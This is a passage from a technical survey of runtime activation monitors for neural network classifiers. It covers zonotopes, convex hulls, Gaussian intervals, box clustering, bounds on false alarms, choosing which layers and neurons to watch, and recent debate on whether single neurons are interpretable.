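Programs that verify neural networks often use zonotopes, as in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026). These programs start from a known region of inputs, often a box, and calculate what each layer does to it. A layer's weighted sums turn a zonotope into another zonotope exactly, and only the non-linear function requires an approximation.

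To use a zonotope, a monitor has to fit one around a set of recorded vectors. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verification tool, notes that no general algorithm turns an arbitrary set into a zonotope. The fallback is to draw a box around the set and convert the box to a zonotope, which gives the monitor no tighter fit than the box itself.

Researchers have tested few monitors that use zonotopes or polyhedra (shapes with flat sides at any angle). Wu and colleagues looked at both in a preliminary study and chose boxes, partly because the alternatives take more computation.

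The monitor in *Into the Unknown* uses a shape close to a simple zonotope. Lukina and colleagues first apply principal component analysis, which rotates the coordinate axes to follow the main directions in which the vectors vary. They then measure how far a new vector lies from a cluster's centre along each new axis, relative to the size of the cluster's bounding box. At the initial threshold, the accepted region around a cluster is a box in the rotated coordinates, and so a tilted box in the original ones. They noticed in their experiments that the rotation tends to separate the classes further and makes the monitor more precise.

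*p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) uses convex hulls in a detector that mainly relies on statistical tests of an input's distances to its nearest neighbours in the hidden layers. These tests can miss an input that is far from all known data but still clearly closer to one class than to the others, so the detector also rejects an input if its distance from the convex hull of the predicted class exceeds a limit γ.

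Dziedzic and colleagues tried this on artificial data with three classes, each a round cloud of points in the plane, and a network with a hidden layer of two neurons. They set all detectors to accept 96.5 percent of familiar points. When tested on a new cloud far from the three known ones, thresholding the softmax probability accepted every point, whereas p-DkNN rejected them all because of the hull test. On another new cloud, between the known ones, the hull test accounted for 47 percent of p-DkNN's rejections.

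This shows that the hull test can work in two dimensions, but feature vectors usually have dozens or hundreds. Dziedzic and colleagues omitted the hulls from one set of comparisons on image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. An exact hull would be of little use there, because *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) reports that test images fall outside the hull of the training images in feature space too.

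### Intervals that leave out the extremes

All the shapes so far enclose every recorded vector, which makes them sensitive to outliers. Suppose a neuron has an average value of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on 999 training images, and one more image gives it the value 9. The upper bound of the box rises to 9, so the monitor will accept values that high even if the image was mislabelled or damaged.

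In *Gaussian-Based Runtime Detection of Out-of-distribution Inputs for Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2021) calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the recorded values for each class and neuron. They use the interval from μ − κσ to μ + κσ instead of the one from the minimum to the maximum. They set κ to 2, which covers about 95 percent of the values if these follow a Gaussian distribution. In the example above, the outlier moves the upper end of this interval only from 2.0 to about 2.1.

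To avoid frequent false alarms, the monitor by Hashemi and colleagues counts the neurons whose values lie within their intervals and warns only if the count falls below a threshold. With 40 independent neurons that each stay within their interval 95 percent of the time, all 40 would do so for only 0.95⁴⁰, or 13 percent, of ordinary inputs, so a monitor that warned whenever any value fell outside its interval would raise false alarms on the other 87 percent. When the monitor covers several layers, it warns if any layer's count falls below that layer's threshold.

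| | Box monitor | Gaussian interval monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Range for each neuron | minimum to maximum of a cluster | μ − κσ to μ + κσ over the whole class |
| Warning | one value outside, in every box of the class | too many values outside |
| Correctly classified training inputs | never trigger a warning | may trigger a warning |
| One neuron with an extreme value | always triggers a warning | triggers none if the others are normal |

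The Gaussian monitor is therefore more resistant to outliers, but it lacks the guarantee about training inputs. It also treats a value just outside the interval the same as one a hundred times too large.

Hashemi and colleagues compared the two monitors on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, holding out some classes as novel, as Henzinger and colleagues had done. In each experiment, they adjusted the Gaussian monitor's threshold until its false-alarm rate was similar to the box monitor's. They define this rate as the share of warnings that were wrong. The Gaussian monitor's detection rate was mostly comparable or better, and clearly better on CIFAR-10. Both monitors sometimes had low detection rates or many false alarms, which Hashemi and colleagues consider a problem for industrial use.

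They find the result surprising because their monitor treats each neuron separately, unlike "multi-dimensional boxes", but a single box also treats neurons separately. Only the division into clusters records which values occurred together, so the experiment suggests that tolerating a few violations can help at least as much as clustering. It doesn't isolate either effect, because the two monitors differ in both respects and in how they set their ranges.

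The Gaussian assumption is doubtful. Hashemi and colleagues plotted the values of one randomly chosen neuron for each of twelve combinations of dataset and layer. Some plots matched the bell curve closely and others did not. ReLU neurons fit the assumption poorly because their values cannot be negative and are often exactly zero. The first neuron in the two-neuron example has a mean of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.016 for class A, so its interval runs from −0.02 to 0.044 and no input can violate the lower bound.

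Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan recommend Chebyshev's inequality instead of the Gaussian rule. It holds for any distribution with a finite standard deviation, and limits the share of values that lie κ or more standard deviations from the mean to 1/κ². For κ = 2, it guarantees only 75 percent coverage, compared with 95 percent under the Gaussian rule. Guaranteeing 95 percent requires κ ≈ 4.5, which makes the intervals more than twice as wide, so they miss more unusual values. In the experiments by Hashemi and colleagues, however, the exact coverage matters little, because they set the warning threshold from the number of violations that known inputs produced.

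## How coarse should the accepted region be?

A monitor raises false alarms on ordinary inputs if its accepted region is too tight, and misses novel inputs if the region is too loose. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka want the abstraction to be "abstract enough, but not too abstract". *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a network is safe under a monitor that warns about every input, but the network then performs badly. A monitor that accepts every input raises no false alarms but also detects nothing.

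### The controls

| Control | Used with | To loosen the region |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming distance γ | on/off patterns | raise γ |
| Clustering threshold τ | boxes | raise τ, which gives fewer and larger boxes |
| Enlargement of the bounds | boxes | widen the margin |
| Number of watched neurons | both | watch fewer neurons |
| Number of violations tolerated | boxes | tolerate more |

Each watched neuron adds a condition, so watching more neurons can only shrink the accepted region. Suppose a novel input has a 90 percent chance of staying within the box on each neuron, independently of the others. It passes a box on 10 neurons 35 percent of the time and a box on 40 neurons 1.5 percent of the time. But familiar inputs must meet the same conditions. If they stay within range 99.9 percent of the time on each neuron, a box on 40 neurons produces false alarms on 4 percent of them.

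Widening every interval of a box by 10 percent multiplies the box's volume by 45 with 40 neurons and by about 3,000 with 84, but has no effect on intervals of zero width. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan instead add a small constant δ at both ends of every interval. This widens zero-width intervals too, but the same δ may be large for one neuron and negligible for another. A more principled way to set the margin is to calculate how far small input changes can move each neuron's value, which a later section covers.

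### How researchers set them

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka raise γ gradually, checking the monitor on a validation set of labelled images that should resemble those in operation. They stop when an unseen pattern is likely to mean a wrong prediction. With γ = 0, their stop-sign monitor warned about a third of the validation images, although the network misclassified only about 3 percent, so they considered the region too tight. They raised γ to 2 for digits and 3 for the stop sign. Since the validation set contains only known classes, this tunes the monitor to catch misclassifications and may not give the best γ for novel inputs.

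Henzinger and colleagues used τ = 0.07 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On GTSRB they had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to cover the ordinary range of values, so they raised τ to 0.3 and enlarged the boxes by 10 percent.

They also describe how to choose the enlargement from data. For each vector outside the boxes, they draw a line from the box's centre to the vector and calculate how much the box would have to grow to reach it. The engineer can then plot false alarms and detections against the enlargement and choose a value from the curve. In a test on MNIST with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9 percent was enough to remove all false alarms. They chose this value using the same images on which they measured the result, so new images of digits could need a larger one.

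The distance can also help diagnose a false alarm. If the vector lies just outside the box, Henzinger and colleagues consider the abstraction too precise and recommend enlarging it. If the vector lies far outside, they attribute the alarm to a gap in the training data. Enlarging the box to include such a vector would also admit the vectors in between.

The size of the boxes also depends on which data is recorded. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) examined a network that misclassified only 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Those images were often outliers, and including them made the bounding boxes much larger.

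*Monitizer* (2024) is an open-source tool with 19 monitors that tunes their settings automatically by random search, grid search or gradient descent. The user still has to state the objective, such as how many false alarms are acceptable, and supply data to measure it on.

### A limit on false alarms from a single box

We can bound the expected false alarm rate of a single box with no margin, whatever the distribution of the neuron values. The bound requires only that the n recorded vectors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable.

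1. Put all n + 1 vectors together, and ask of each one whether it would fall outside the box around the other n.
2. It does so only if it alone has the highest or the lowest value of some neuron.
3. With d neurons there are d highest and d lowest values, so at most 2d of the n + 1 vectors can fall outside.
4. The new vector is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the probability that it falls outside is at most 2d/(n + 1).

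If several vectors share an extreme value, as often happens when a ReLU neuron is off, the probability is lower still.

| Neurons d | Vectors n | Limit on false alarms | Example of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,000 | 1.3% | one MNIST digit, last hidden layer |
| 84 | 1,000 | 16.8% | a GTSRB class with 1,000 images, last hidden layer |
| 512 | 5,000 | 20.5% | one CIFAR-10 class in a ResNet-18 network |
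| 512 | 500 | none | one CIFAR-100 class in the same network |

The limit becomes uninformative once 2d exceeds n, because it is then 100 percent or more. With 6,000 vectors, it gives no assurance for a monitor that watches more than about 3,000 neurons. The actual false-alarm rate may still be low, since neurons tend to reach their extremes on the same inputs, but the engineer has to measure it.

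The argument is a simple case of scenario optimisation, which studies solutions that must satisfy a constraint for every sample. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) defines the support set as the samples whose removal would change the solution. For a box, these are the at most 2d vectors that set its bounds. *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization* (2014) uses the number of such samples to put an upper limit on the probability that the solution fails the constraint for a new sample. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) counts two such samples per dimension in a cuboid example.

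The 1.3 percent limit applies to the average over all the datasets the engineer might have collected, so one particular box could have a higher false-alarm rate. If the vectors are independent, the standard formula of scenario optimisation gives 95 percent confidence that a box around 6,000 vectors from 40 neurons has a false-alarm rate below about 1.6 percent.

### Why the limit needs fresh data

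The vectors in the box usually come from the images used to train the network. Training adjusts the weights to fit those images, so their feature vectors may differ systematically from those of new images, in which case the two sets of vectors are not exchangeable. The networks of Henzinger and colleagues classified 99 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 71 to 95 percent of the test images, depending on the number of classes. Given this gap in accuracy, the hidden values may well differ between training and test images too.

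The remedy is to build the box from images that the network has not trained on. Henzinger and colleagues note that their method permits this, although they would typically reuse the training data. However, lowering the limit to 1 percent for 40 neurons takes 7,999 correctly classified images of each class, and MNIST has only about 6,000 training images per digit. The guarantee of never triggering a warning also then applies to the held-out images instead of the training images.

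Even with fresh data, the limit covers only new inputs that come from the same source and that the network classifies correctly. It doesn't hold in fog if the recorded images all show clear weather.

### Why clustering breaks the argument

The argument assumes that leaving out one vector changes the box only if that vector sets one of the box's bounds. With k-means, leaving out one vector can also shift the cluster centres, which can move other vectors into different clusters and change several boxes. More than 2d vectors could then fall outside the boxes around the others.

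A modified version of the argument works if the engineer finds the k cluster centres on separate data and leaves them fixed. Each vector then belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre. At most 2d vectors determine each cluster's bounds, so the limit becomes 2dk/(n + 1). For 40 neurons, 6,000 vectors and three clusters, that is 4 percent, three times the limit for a single box. Clustering tightens the region but leaves each box with fewer vectors from which to estimate its bounds.

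### Boxes can be mostly empty

None of this limits the number of misses. A huge box would easily satisfy the limit on false alarms, and in high dimensions even the tightest box can contain a lot of empty space.

To see how much, suppose the recorded vectors fill a ball. The smallest box around it is a cube, and for an even number of dimensions d the ball takes up a fraction (π/4)^(d/2) / (d/2)! of that cube:

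| Dimensions | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 40 | about 3 × 10⁻²¹ (as a fraction) |

The rest of the volume lies towards the corners. In 40 dimensions, a corner is √40 (about 6.3) times as far from the centre as the middle of a face is. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) search for corners far from all training data to test what the network does there.

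The calculation shows that a box can fit tightly around the data even if most of the box doesn't resemble the data. The fraction for 40 dimensions is not the probability that the monitor catches a novel input, because novel inputs don't spread evenly over the box. The recorded vectors also may not form a ball. If the neurons varied independently and evenly over their ranges, no large region of the box would be systematically empty.

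It also doesn't mean that watching fewer neurons would help. A box on ten of the 40 neurons has a larger share of its volume near the data, but it accepts every vector that the box on all 40 accepts, and more.

### Convex hulls exclude almost everything

A convex hull excludes the empty corners, but in high dimensions it also excludes most new inputs of the known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that most of a high-dimensional object's volume lies near its boundary. In a 40-dimensional ball, for example, 87 percent of the volume lies in the outermost 5 percent of the radius. Most new points land in this outer shell, where the hull of a finite sample leaves large gaps.

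*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the dimension d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the sample's convex hull unless the sample has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. The formula gives 26,000 points for 40 dimensions and 52 billion for 84, but these figures are only rough because the theorem is about the limit of high dimension.

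They then tested real images, using a ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, to turn each image into 512 values. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these values at random. The table shows the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Values used | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

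With 30 values, a single box around the 50,000 CIFAR training images would exclude at most 0.12 percent of the test images on average, whereas the hull excluded practically all of them. The figure for the box follows from the limit above, which applies because the network had not trained on the CIFAR images, provided the test images come from the same source as the training images.

If there are more neurons than recorded vectors, the hull is flat, like a triangle in three-dimensional space. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* concludes that a new point will then almost never lie inside it, so computing the hull is useless. This would happen for a CIFAR-100 class, which has 500 training images, in a layer of 512 neurons.

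Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts these facts but disputes the conclusion that networks always extrapolate. The feature vectors may lie on a curved surface with few dimensions. For example, if two neurons respond to a single underlying quantity, their joint values can trace a curve. A new point between two recorded ones along this curve represents an ordinary value of the quantity, but it lies off the straight line between them and therefore outside their hull.

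Bonnasse-Gahot looked for such a surface by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it, on the outputs of hidden layers with 128 neurons. Compressing these outputs to eight or even four numbers preserved the accuracy of MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. Almost all test images lay inside the hull of the training images in compressed spaces of two to eight dimensions, and about half did in 16 dimensions.

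The two results are compatible because they concern hulls in different spaces. The result on raw neuron values matters more for a monitor, because a monitor that accepted only inputs inside that hull would warn about nearly every input. A hull in the compressed space would avoid those false alarms, but Bonnasse-Gahot tested only images from known classes. An autoencoder that has learned to compress familiar vectors might also place novel ones inside the hull.

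Bonnasse-Gahot also found that a point's distance to the nearest training example predicted correct classification better than whether the point was inside the hull. The network classified points just outside the hull well if they were close to training data, and points inside it less accurately if they were far from training data. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the hull of the training images in pixel space, but much closer to it than random points do. A monitor that uses a hull should therefore also accept points within some distance of it, as the detector by Dziedzic and colleagues does.

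### Measuring how much space clustering removes

Clustering is the usual way to remove empty space from boxes, and Wu and colleagues propose measuring its effect with clustering coverage. They draw one global box around all n vectors of a class and divide each side into n equal parts to form a grid of cells. They then count the cells that the smaller boxes around the clusters touch and divide by the total number of cells. They ignore neurons that have the same value in every vector.

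Their example uses the five points from the previous section, with three points in one cluster and two in the other. The global box runs from 0.1 to 1.0 on one axis and from 0.2 to 1.0 on the other. Dividing each side into five equal parts gives 25 cells of 0.18 by 0.16. The box around the three points touches four cells, and the box around the other two touches three, so the coverage is 7/25 = 0.28.

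The true share of the area is only 0.125. The measure is higher because it counts a whole cell even if a box barely touches it. With many neurons, the coverage also becomes tiny for geometric reasons. A cluster box that spans half of each side of the global box covers roughly a quarter of it with two neurons, but less than a trillionth with 40. The absolute value is therefore a poor guide to how good the clustering is. Wu and colleagues use the measure to find the range of τ in which the coverage changes, so that the engineer can concentrate on it.

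They tested this with 480 monitors on MNIST, one for each combination of twelve values of τ between 0.01 and 1, ten digits and four layers. The test set consisted of 10,000 digits and 10,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures as unknown inputs. For the output layer, they found:

- The coverage barely changed near either end of the range of τ.
- The monitors raised few false alarms but missed many unknown inputs, so most boxes were too large.
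- Lowering τ could greatly reduce the misses, and the number of correctly accepted digits usually changed only when τ was below 0.1.
- For the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, τ made no difference to the results.

These results support using a small τ, such as the 0.07 that Henzinger and colleagues used, and a separate τ for each class, as Wu and colleagues recommend. However, clothes are easy to tell from digits, and detecting unknown digits might need a different setting.

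Wu and colleagues offer a second indicator that needs no unknown inputs. They also build boxes around the vectors of *misclassified* training images, and their monitor outputs "uncertain" when a vector lies in both kinds of box. Many uncertain outputs mean that the boxes are too coarse or that the network doesn't separate right from wrong predictions well. A small τ usually reduced the number of uncertain outputs to zero, but they point out that this can also happen because each cluster has shrunk to a single vector, which makes the boxes pointless.

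Yahiaoui and colleagues varied the number of clusters and the clustering algorithm. Complete linkage generally worked best for boxes. It merges clusters according to the distance between their farthest members, which keeps them compact. K-means did worse. Single linkage uses the distance between the closest members, so it can produce long chains whose boxes contain much empty space, and adding clusters hardly changed its results.

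With complete linkage, more clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10 but slightly worsened it on CIFAR-100 when the novel images resembled the known ones. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the bounds of small clusters. Their default number of clusters is the square root of the number of images in the class, which gives about 70 clusters averaging 71 images for a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 images, and 22 clusters averaging 23 images for a CIFAR-100 class with 500.

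They also replace the yes-or-no test with a warning score. For each box of the predicted class, they count the bounds that the new vector violates, and the smallest count is the score. The engineer can then adjust the number of tolerated violations without rebuilding the boxes. A variant adds up how far the values lie outside their intervals, so small violations count less than large ones.

### When is a box finished?

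Henzinger and colleagues state in a proposition that a warning proves the prediction wrong once the abstraction has converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge it. This is true almost by definition. If the monitor warned about a correctly classified input, the input's feature vector would lie outside the abstraction. Adding the input to the record would then enlarge the abstraction, so it could not have converged. The proposition gives no way to recognise when an abstraction has converged.

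Finite data cannot confirm that the false-alarm rate is zero. If 10,000 fresh images of known classes trigger no warning, the engineer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.03 percent. A box also has no clear point at which it stops growing. If a neuron's values are independent draws from a continuous distribution, then after n values the next one extends the recorded range with probability 2/(n + 1), which falls as n grows but never reaches zero. Going from 6,000 vectors to 60,000 would produce 4.6 further extensions of the neuron's interval on average.

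Henzinger and colleagues simulated convergence by adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes and then running the monitor on the same images. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, because the boxes now included those images. The detection of novel inputs often barely changed. In those cases, the boxes could grow enough to include the missing ordinary inputs without taking in many novel ones.

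Even true convergence would only rule out false alarms, not missed detections, since a box that covers every possible feature vector has also converged but never detects anything.

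## Which layers and neurons should be watched?

Most activation monitors watch a layer near the output, on the assumption that its values are similar within a class and different across classes. High accuracy is good evidence that the values differ across classes, because the network's raw outputs are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's values. A network that classifies 99 percent of images correctly must therefore give images of different classes different values in that layer.

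Accuracy is much weaker evidence that vectors within a class are similar. A classifier is correct whenever a vector falls on the right side of the boundaries between classes. The network in the earlier two-neuron example predicts class A for every vector with n₁ < 0.6n₂, however far it is from the training data.

### What late layers lose

Networks are trained only to separate the known classes, so a late layer can lose the information that makes an input novel. For example, a network trained to tell cats from cars can do so by detecting fur and wheels, and a dog may then produce nearly the same values as a cat. If two images have the same feature vector at one layer, every later layer computes the same values for both.

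The output layer loses still more information. The MNIST network has 40 neurons in its last hidden layer and 10 in its output layer, so there are at least 30 independent directions in which the hidden values can change without affecting the outputs. In a smaller network with outputs A = n₁ + n₂ and B = n₃, the hidden vectors (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) give the same outputs, so a monitor on the output layer cannot distinguish them, although a monitor on the hidden layer can.

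In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) tested whether such directions help to detect novel images. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 2,048 values before the output layer and 1,000 classes. They ranked the directions by how strongly each affects the raw outputs, using a singular value decomposition of the output weights. They split each feature vector into an influential part and a remainder, choosing the cut so that the two parts had about the same average length. For each part, they measured how closely its direction matched that of the same part in the most similar training images. The table gives the AUROC.

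| Part of the feature vector | Novel images similar to known ones | Very different novel images |
|---|---|---|
| Influential directions | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| Whole vector | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Remaining directions | 67.5% | 92.7% |

The directions with little effect on the network's output were the best at detecting images very different from the known ones, such as pictures of textures. Zöngür and colleagues' explanation is that the loss does not change along a direction that leaves the outputs unchanged, so training does not push unfamiliar inputs towards the known classes in that direction. For novel images that resembled known ones, the whole vector worked best.

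The experiment's score compares directions and does not use boxes, so a box monitor may behave differently. But the experiment shows that a late hidden layer can hold useful information that the classifier does not use.

### Every combination of three layers

Henzinger and colleagues tested all seven combinations of the MNIST network's last three hidden layers, which have 160, 80 and 40 neurons. They trained networks on the first two to nine digits and tested them on all ten.

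When the network was trained to recognize many digits, monitoring the last hidden layer alone was precise enough, but when it was trained on only a few, combinations of layers did better than any single layer. The example of cats and cars suggests that this is because a network that separates only two or three digits needs few distinctions in its last layer, while an earlier layer may still respond to strokes that the last one does not.

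Most of the extra warnings from the additional layers were correct, but this is partly due to the mix of test images. With two known digits, about 80 percent of the test images are novel, so even extra warnings placed at random would mostly be right. That share falls to about 10 percent with nine known digits. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that single layers miss novel digits than that extra layers add few false alarms.

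Watching more layers takes more data to give the same assurance about false alarms. With one box per class and layer, built from 6,000 fresh images, the limit on false alarms from the previous section rises from 1.3 percent when the monitor watches only the last hidden layer to 9.3 percent when it watches all 280 neurons.

### Separate monitors or one joint monitor

An engineer could also join the feature vectors of several layers into one vector and build a single monitor for it. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that this is more precise, because it records which values occurred together in different layers. They still prefer a separate monitor for each layer, arguing that a network's hierarchical structure makes dependencies between layers less important and that longer vectors are harder to cluster.

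Without clustering, a box around the joined vectors accepts an input exactly when all the separate boxes accept it, because a box checks each neuron separately.

Separate monitors for each layer and a joint monitor differ only when a class has several clusters. Suppose 7s with and without a crossbar form separate clusters in both watched layers. Separate monitors would accept an input that looks like a crossed 7 in one layer and a plain 7 in the other, while a joint monitor could reject it. But k-means adds up squared differences over all neurons, so layers with more neurons or larger values would dominate a joint monitor's clustering.

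### No general rule for the best layer

Wu and colleagues compared the last four layers of the same MNIST network one at a time, plotting precision against recall for each as the clustering threshold τ varied. The output layer worked best on MNIST, although it has only ten values. The information lost by that layer was apparently not needed to tell digits from the clothing images used as unknown inputs.

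On Fashion-MNIST, the fourth-to-last layer usually did better than the last three. In this architecture it is the hidden layer with 160 neurons. Wu and colleagues conclude that there is no general law yet for predicting the best layer.

An engineer therefore has to compare layers on examples of unknown inputs. But the best layer for one kind of unknown input may be a poor choice for another, the same problem Olber and colleagues found when tuning their percentile.

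### Early layers and changes in the sensor data

Fog, blur and sensor noise alter the fine detail of an image, often without changing what it shows. Early layers seem a good place to detect these changes because they compute simple local features such as edges. Later layers may suppress these changes, because training rewards the network for giving the same answer to different pictures of the same thing. If a later layer completely removes the effect of noise, the noise does not affect the answer, so a warning from an early layer would be a false alarm if the goal is to detect errors.

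Early layers are also hard to monitor with boxes because they output so many values. The first convolutional layer of the MNIST network outputs 40 channels of 24 × 24 positions, or 23,040 values. With 6,000 images per class, that is far too many for the limit on false alarms to give any assurance. Shifting the digit by one pixel also changes many of these values, which is another reason to pool each channel.

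Recent evidence on early layers comes mostly from introspection, in which researchers train a second model to predict a network's mistakes from its internal values. Unlike a box monitor, the second model needs labelled examples of mistakes.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a network that locates road users with LiDAR, a laser scanner that represents its surroundings as a cloud of points. They computed five statistics for each channel, such as the mean and the maximum, at an early, a middle and a late point in the network. Their model used these statistics from four successive frames to predict whether the network had missed a road user in the corridor ahead.

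The early and middle layers together gave an AUROC of 70.4 percent. Adding the late layer lowered it to 69.2 percent, and the late layer was clearly the worst when used alone. Yatbaz and colleagues cite earlier work that also favoured early layers for LiDAR because their finer spatial resolution suits sparse point clouds. Even their best monitor was weak. When set to catch 95 percent of the frames with a missed object, it raised false alarms on 76 percent of the other frames.

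Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, got a different result with camera images. They watched all four stages of a ResNet-50 network inside two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR, on the driving datasets KITTI and BDD100K. Using all the stages gave an AUROC 1.9 to 4.9 percentage points higher than using only the last stage. However, for DETR on KITTI, the multi-stage monitor missed 21 percent of the frames with errors at its chosen threshold, compared with 6 percent for the last-stage monitor.

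Keser and Knoll's model learns how much weight to give each stage. For Faster R-CNN, it gave the most weight to the second stage on KITTI and to the third on BDD100K, and almost none to the first on either. They suggest that higher-level features are more robust to the varied weather and lighting in BDD100K. But the detector had been trained on images from BDD100K. Detecting unfamiliar fog is a different task, which neither the LiDAR nor the camera experiment measured separately.

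Weak evidence suggests that deeper layers are more useful to watch for ordinary misclassifications. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) measured how much the frequency content of the activations changes from one layer to the next in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The change averaged 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for correct ones, a difference of 1.9 percent, and the gap was widest in the deeper layers. The standard deviations were about 1, so the two groups overlap almost completely. A detector trained on these and other features reached an AUROC of 91 and 96 percent in two training runs, but 50 percent, no better than guessing, in a third.

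### Choosing neurons within a layer

Watching fewer neurons reduces false alarms and keeps a binary decision diagram small, but it matters which ones the engineer leaves out.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka choose neurons by their influence on the output. For each neuron nᵢ and the output n_c of class c, they compute the derivative ∂n_c/∂nᵢ, which measures how much the output changes when the neuron's value changes slightly. They monitor the neurons whose derivatives have large absolute values. In the last hidden layer, the derivative is the weight that connects the neuron to the output, if the output layer is linear.

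In the two-neuron example, output A = 0.1n₁ + 0.8n₂, so this rule would select n₂ for class A. For a new input with the feature vector (0.15, 0.35), the network predicts A, since output A is 0.295 and output B is 0.235. The full box for A rejects the vector because no training input of that class gave n₁ a value above 0.04. A monitor that watches only n₂ accepts it because 0.35 lies between 0.27 and 0.39.

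Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka picked the 21 neurons of their stop-sign monitor this way. They didn't compare these with 21 random neurons or with the whole layer, so the experiment does not show how much the selection helped.

Selecting influential neurons makes sense for detecting wrong answers. It may be a poor choice for detecting inputs very different from the training data, because Zöngür and colleagues detected these best in directions with little influence on the output. But these directions usually mix many neurons, so the result does not directly show which single neurons to keep.

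Henzinger and colleagues mentioned principal component analysis as a way to identify the neurons relevant to a class, but did not try it. An engineer using it to select neurons would have to pick those that contribute most to the directions in which the training vectors vary most. The engineer could instead build the boxes along those directions, as Lukina and colleagues did.

Activations can vary a lot along a direction that doesn't affect the network's answer. Zöngür and colleagues examined the direction that adds the same amount to every raw output, which leaves all softmax percentages unchanged. In their ResNet-50, it aligned most strongly with the direction of greatest variation in the training data. They got an AUROC of 71.6 percent when they used only the directions of low variation to detect images very different from the training data. When they moved this one direction into the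 low-variation group, the AUROC rose to 90.6 percent. An engineer who kept only the top principal components could therefore keep directions that are irrelevant to the answer and discard ones that would help detect novel inputs.

For on/off patterns, another option is to keep only the neurons with a stable sign, which are on for nearly all training inputs of a class or off for nearly all of them. Suppose a layer has 10 such neurons and 30 others that each switch on independently for half of the inputs. Those 30 can form about 1.1 billion patterns, so 6,000 training images cover almost none of them. With γ = 0, a monitor that included those 30 would warn on nearly every new image of the class.

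Now suppose the monitor watches only the 10 stable neurons and accepts only their usual pattern. If each neuron deviates on one familiar input in a thousand, the false-alarm rate is at most 1 percent. But the monitor can no longer detect unusual combinations among the other 30 neurons. Real neurons are not independent, so this calculation illustrates the trade-off but doesn't predict its size in practice.

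### Does each neuron stand for one concept?

Boxes and on/off patterns treat every neuron as a meaningful axis. Their basic guarantee holds even if the neurons aren't meaningful, because a box drawn along any set of axes still contains every recorded vector. But a warning is harder to interpret if a neuron responds to several unrelated things, because a positive value doesn't show which of them is in the image.

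Neurons may be special because ReLU acts on each one separately, so rotating the axes before applying it would generally change what the network computes. Still, many interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network do, came to doubt that single neurons were the right units. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of them. If a monitor recorded this neuron's range of values for the class "car", a cat's face could also produce a value in that range.

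In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. Almost no neuron in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1 was easy to interpret. Changing the architecture, while keeping the model size and training data the same, made 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret. Activation monitors usually watch late layers, and this result suggests that a late neuron's meaning depends on the architecture and that engineers should check it for their own network.

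Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7 percent have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's value, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two poles. Cammarata calls the overall view a working hypothesis and notes that the numbers depend on the chosen thresholds, especially for weak activations.

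Two other papers from 2026 support parts of this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to separate mixed concepts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) found that neurons are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely. In one test, keeping just the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active parts of a model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

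inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9 percent allowance to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number rose about twentyfold. So even if each neuron has a clear meaning, an engineer who watches only a few dozen may leave out most of those that matter for a given input.

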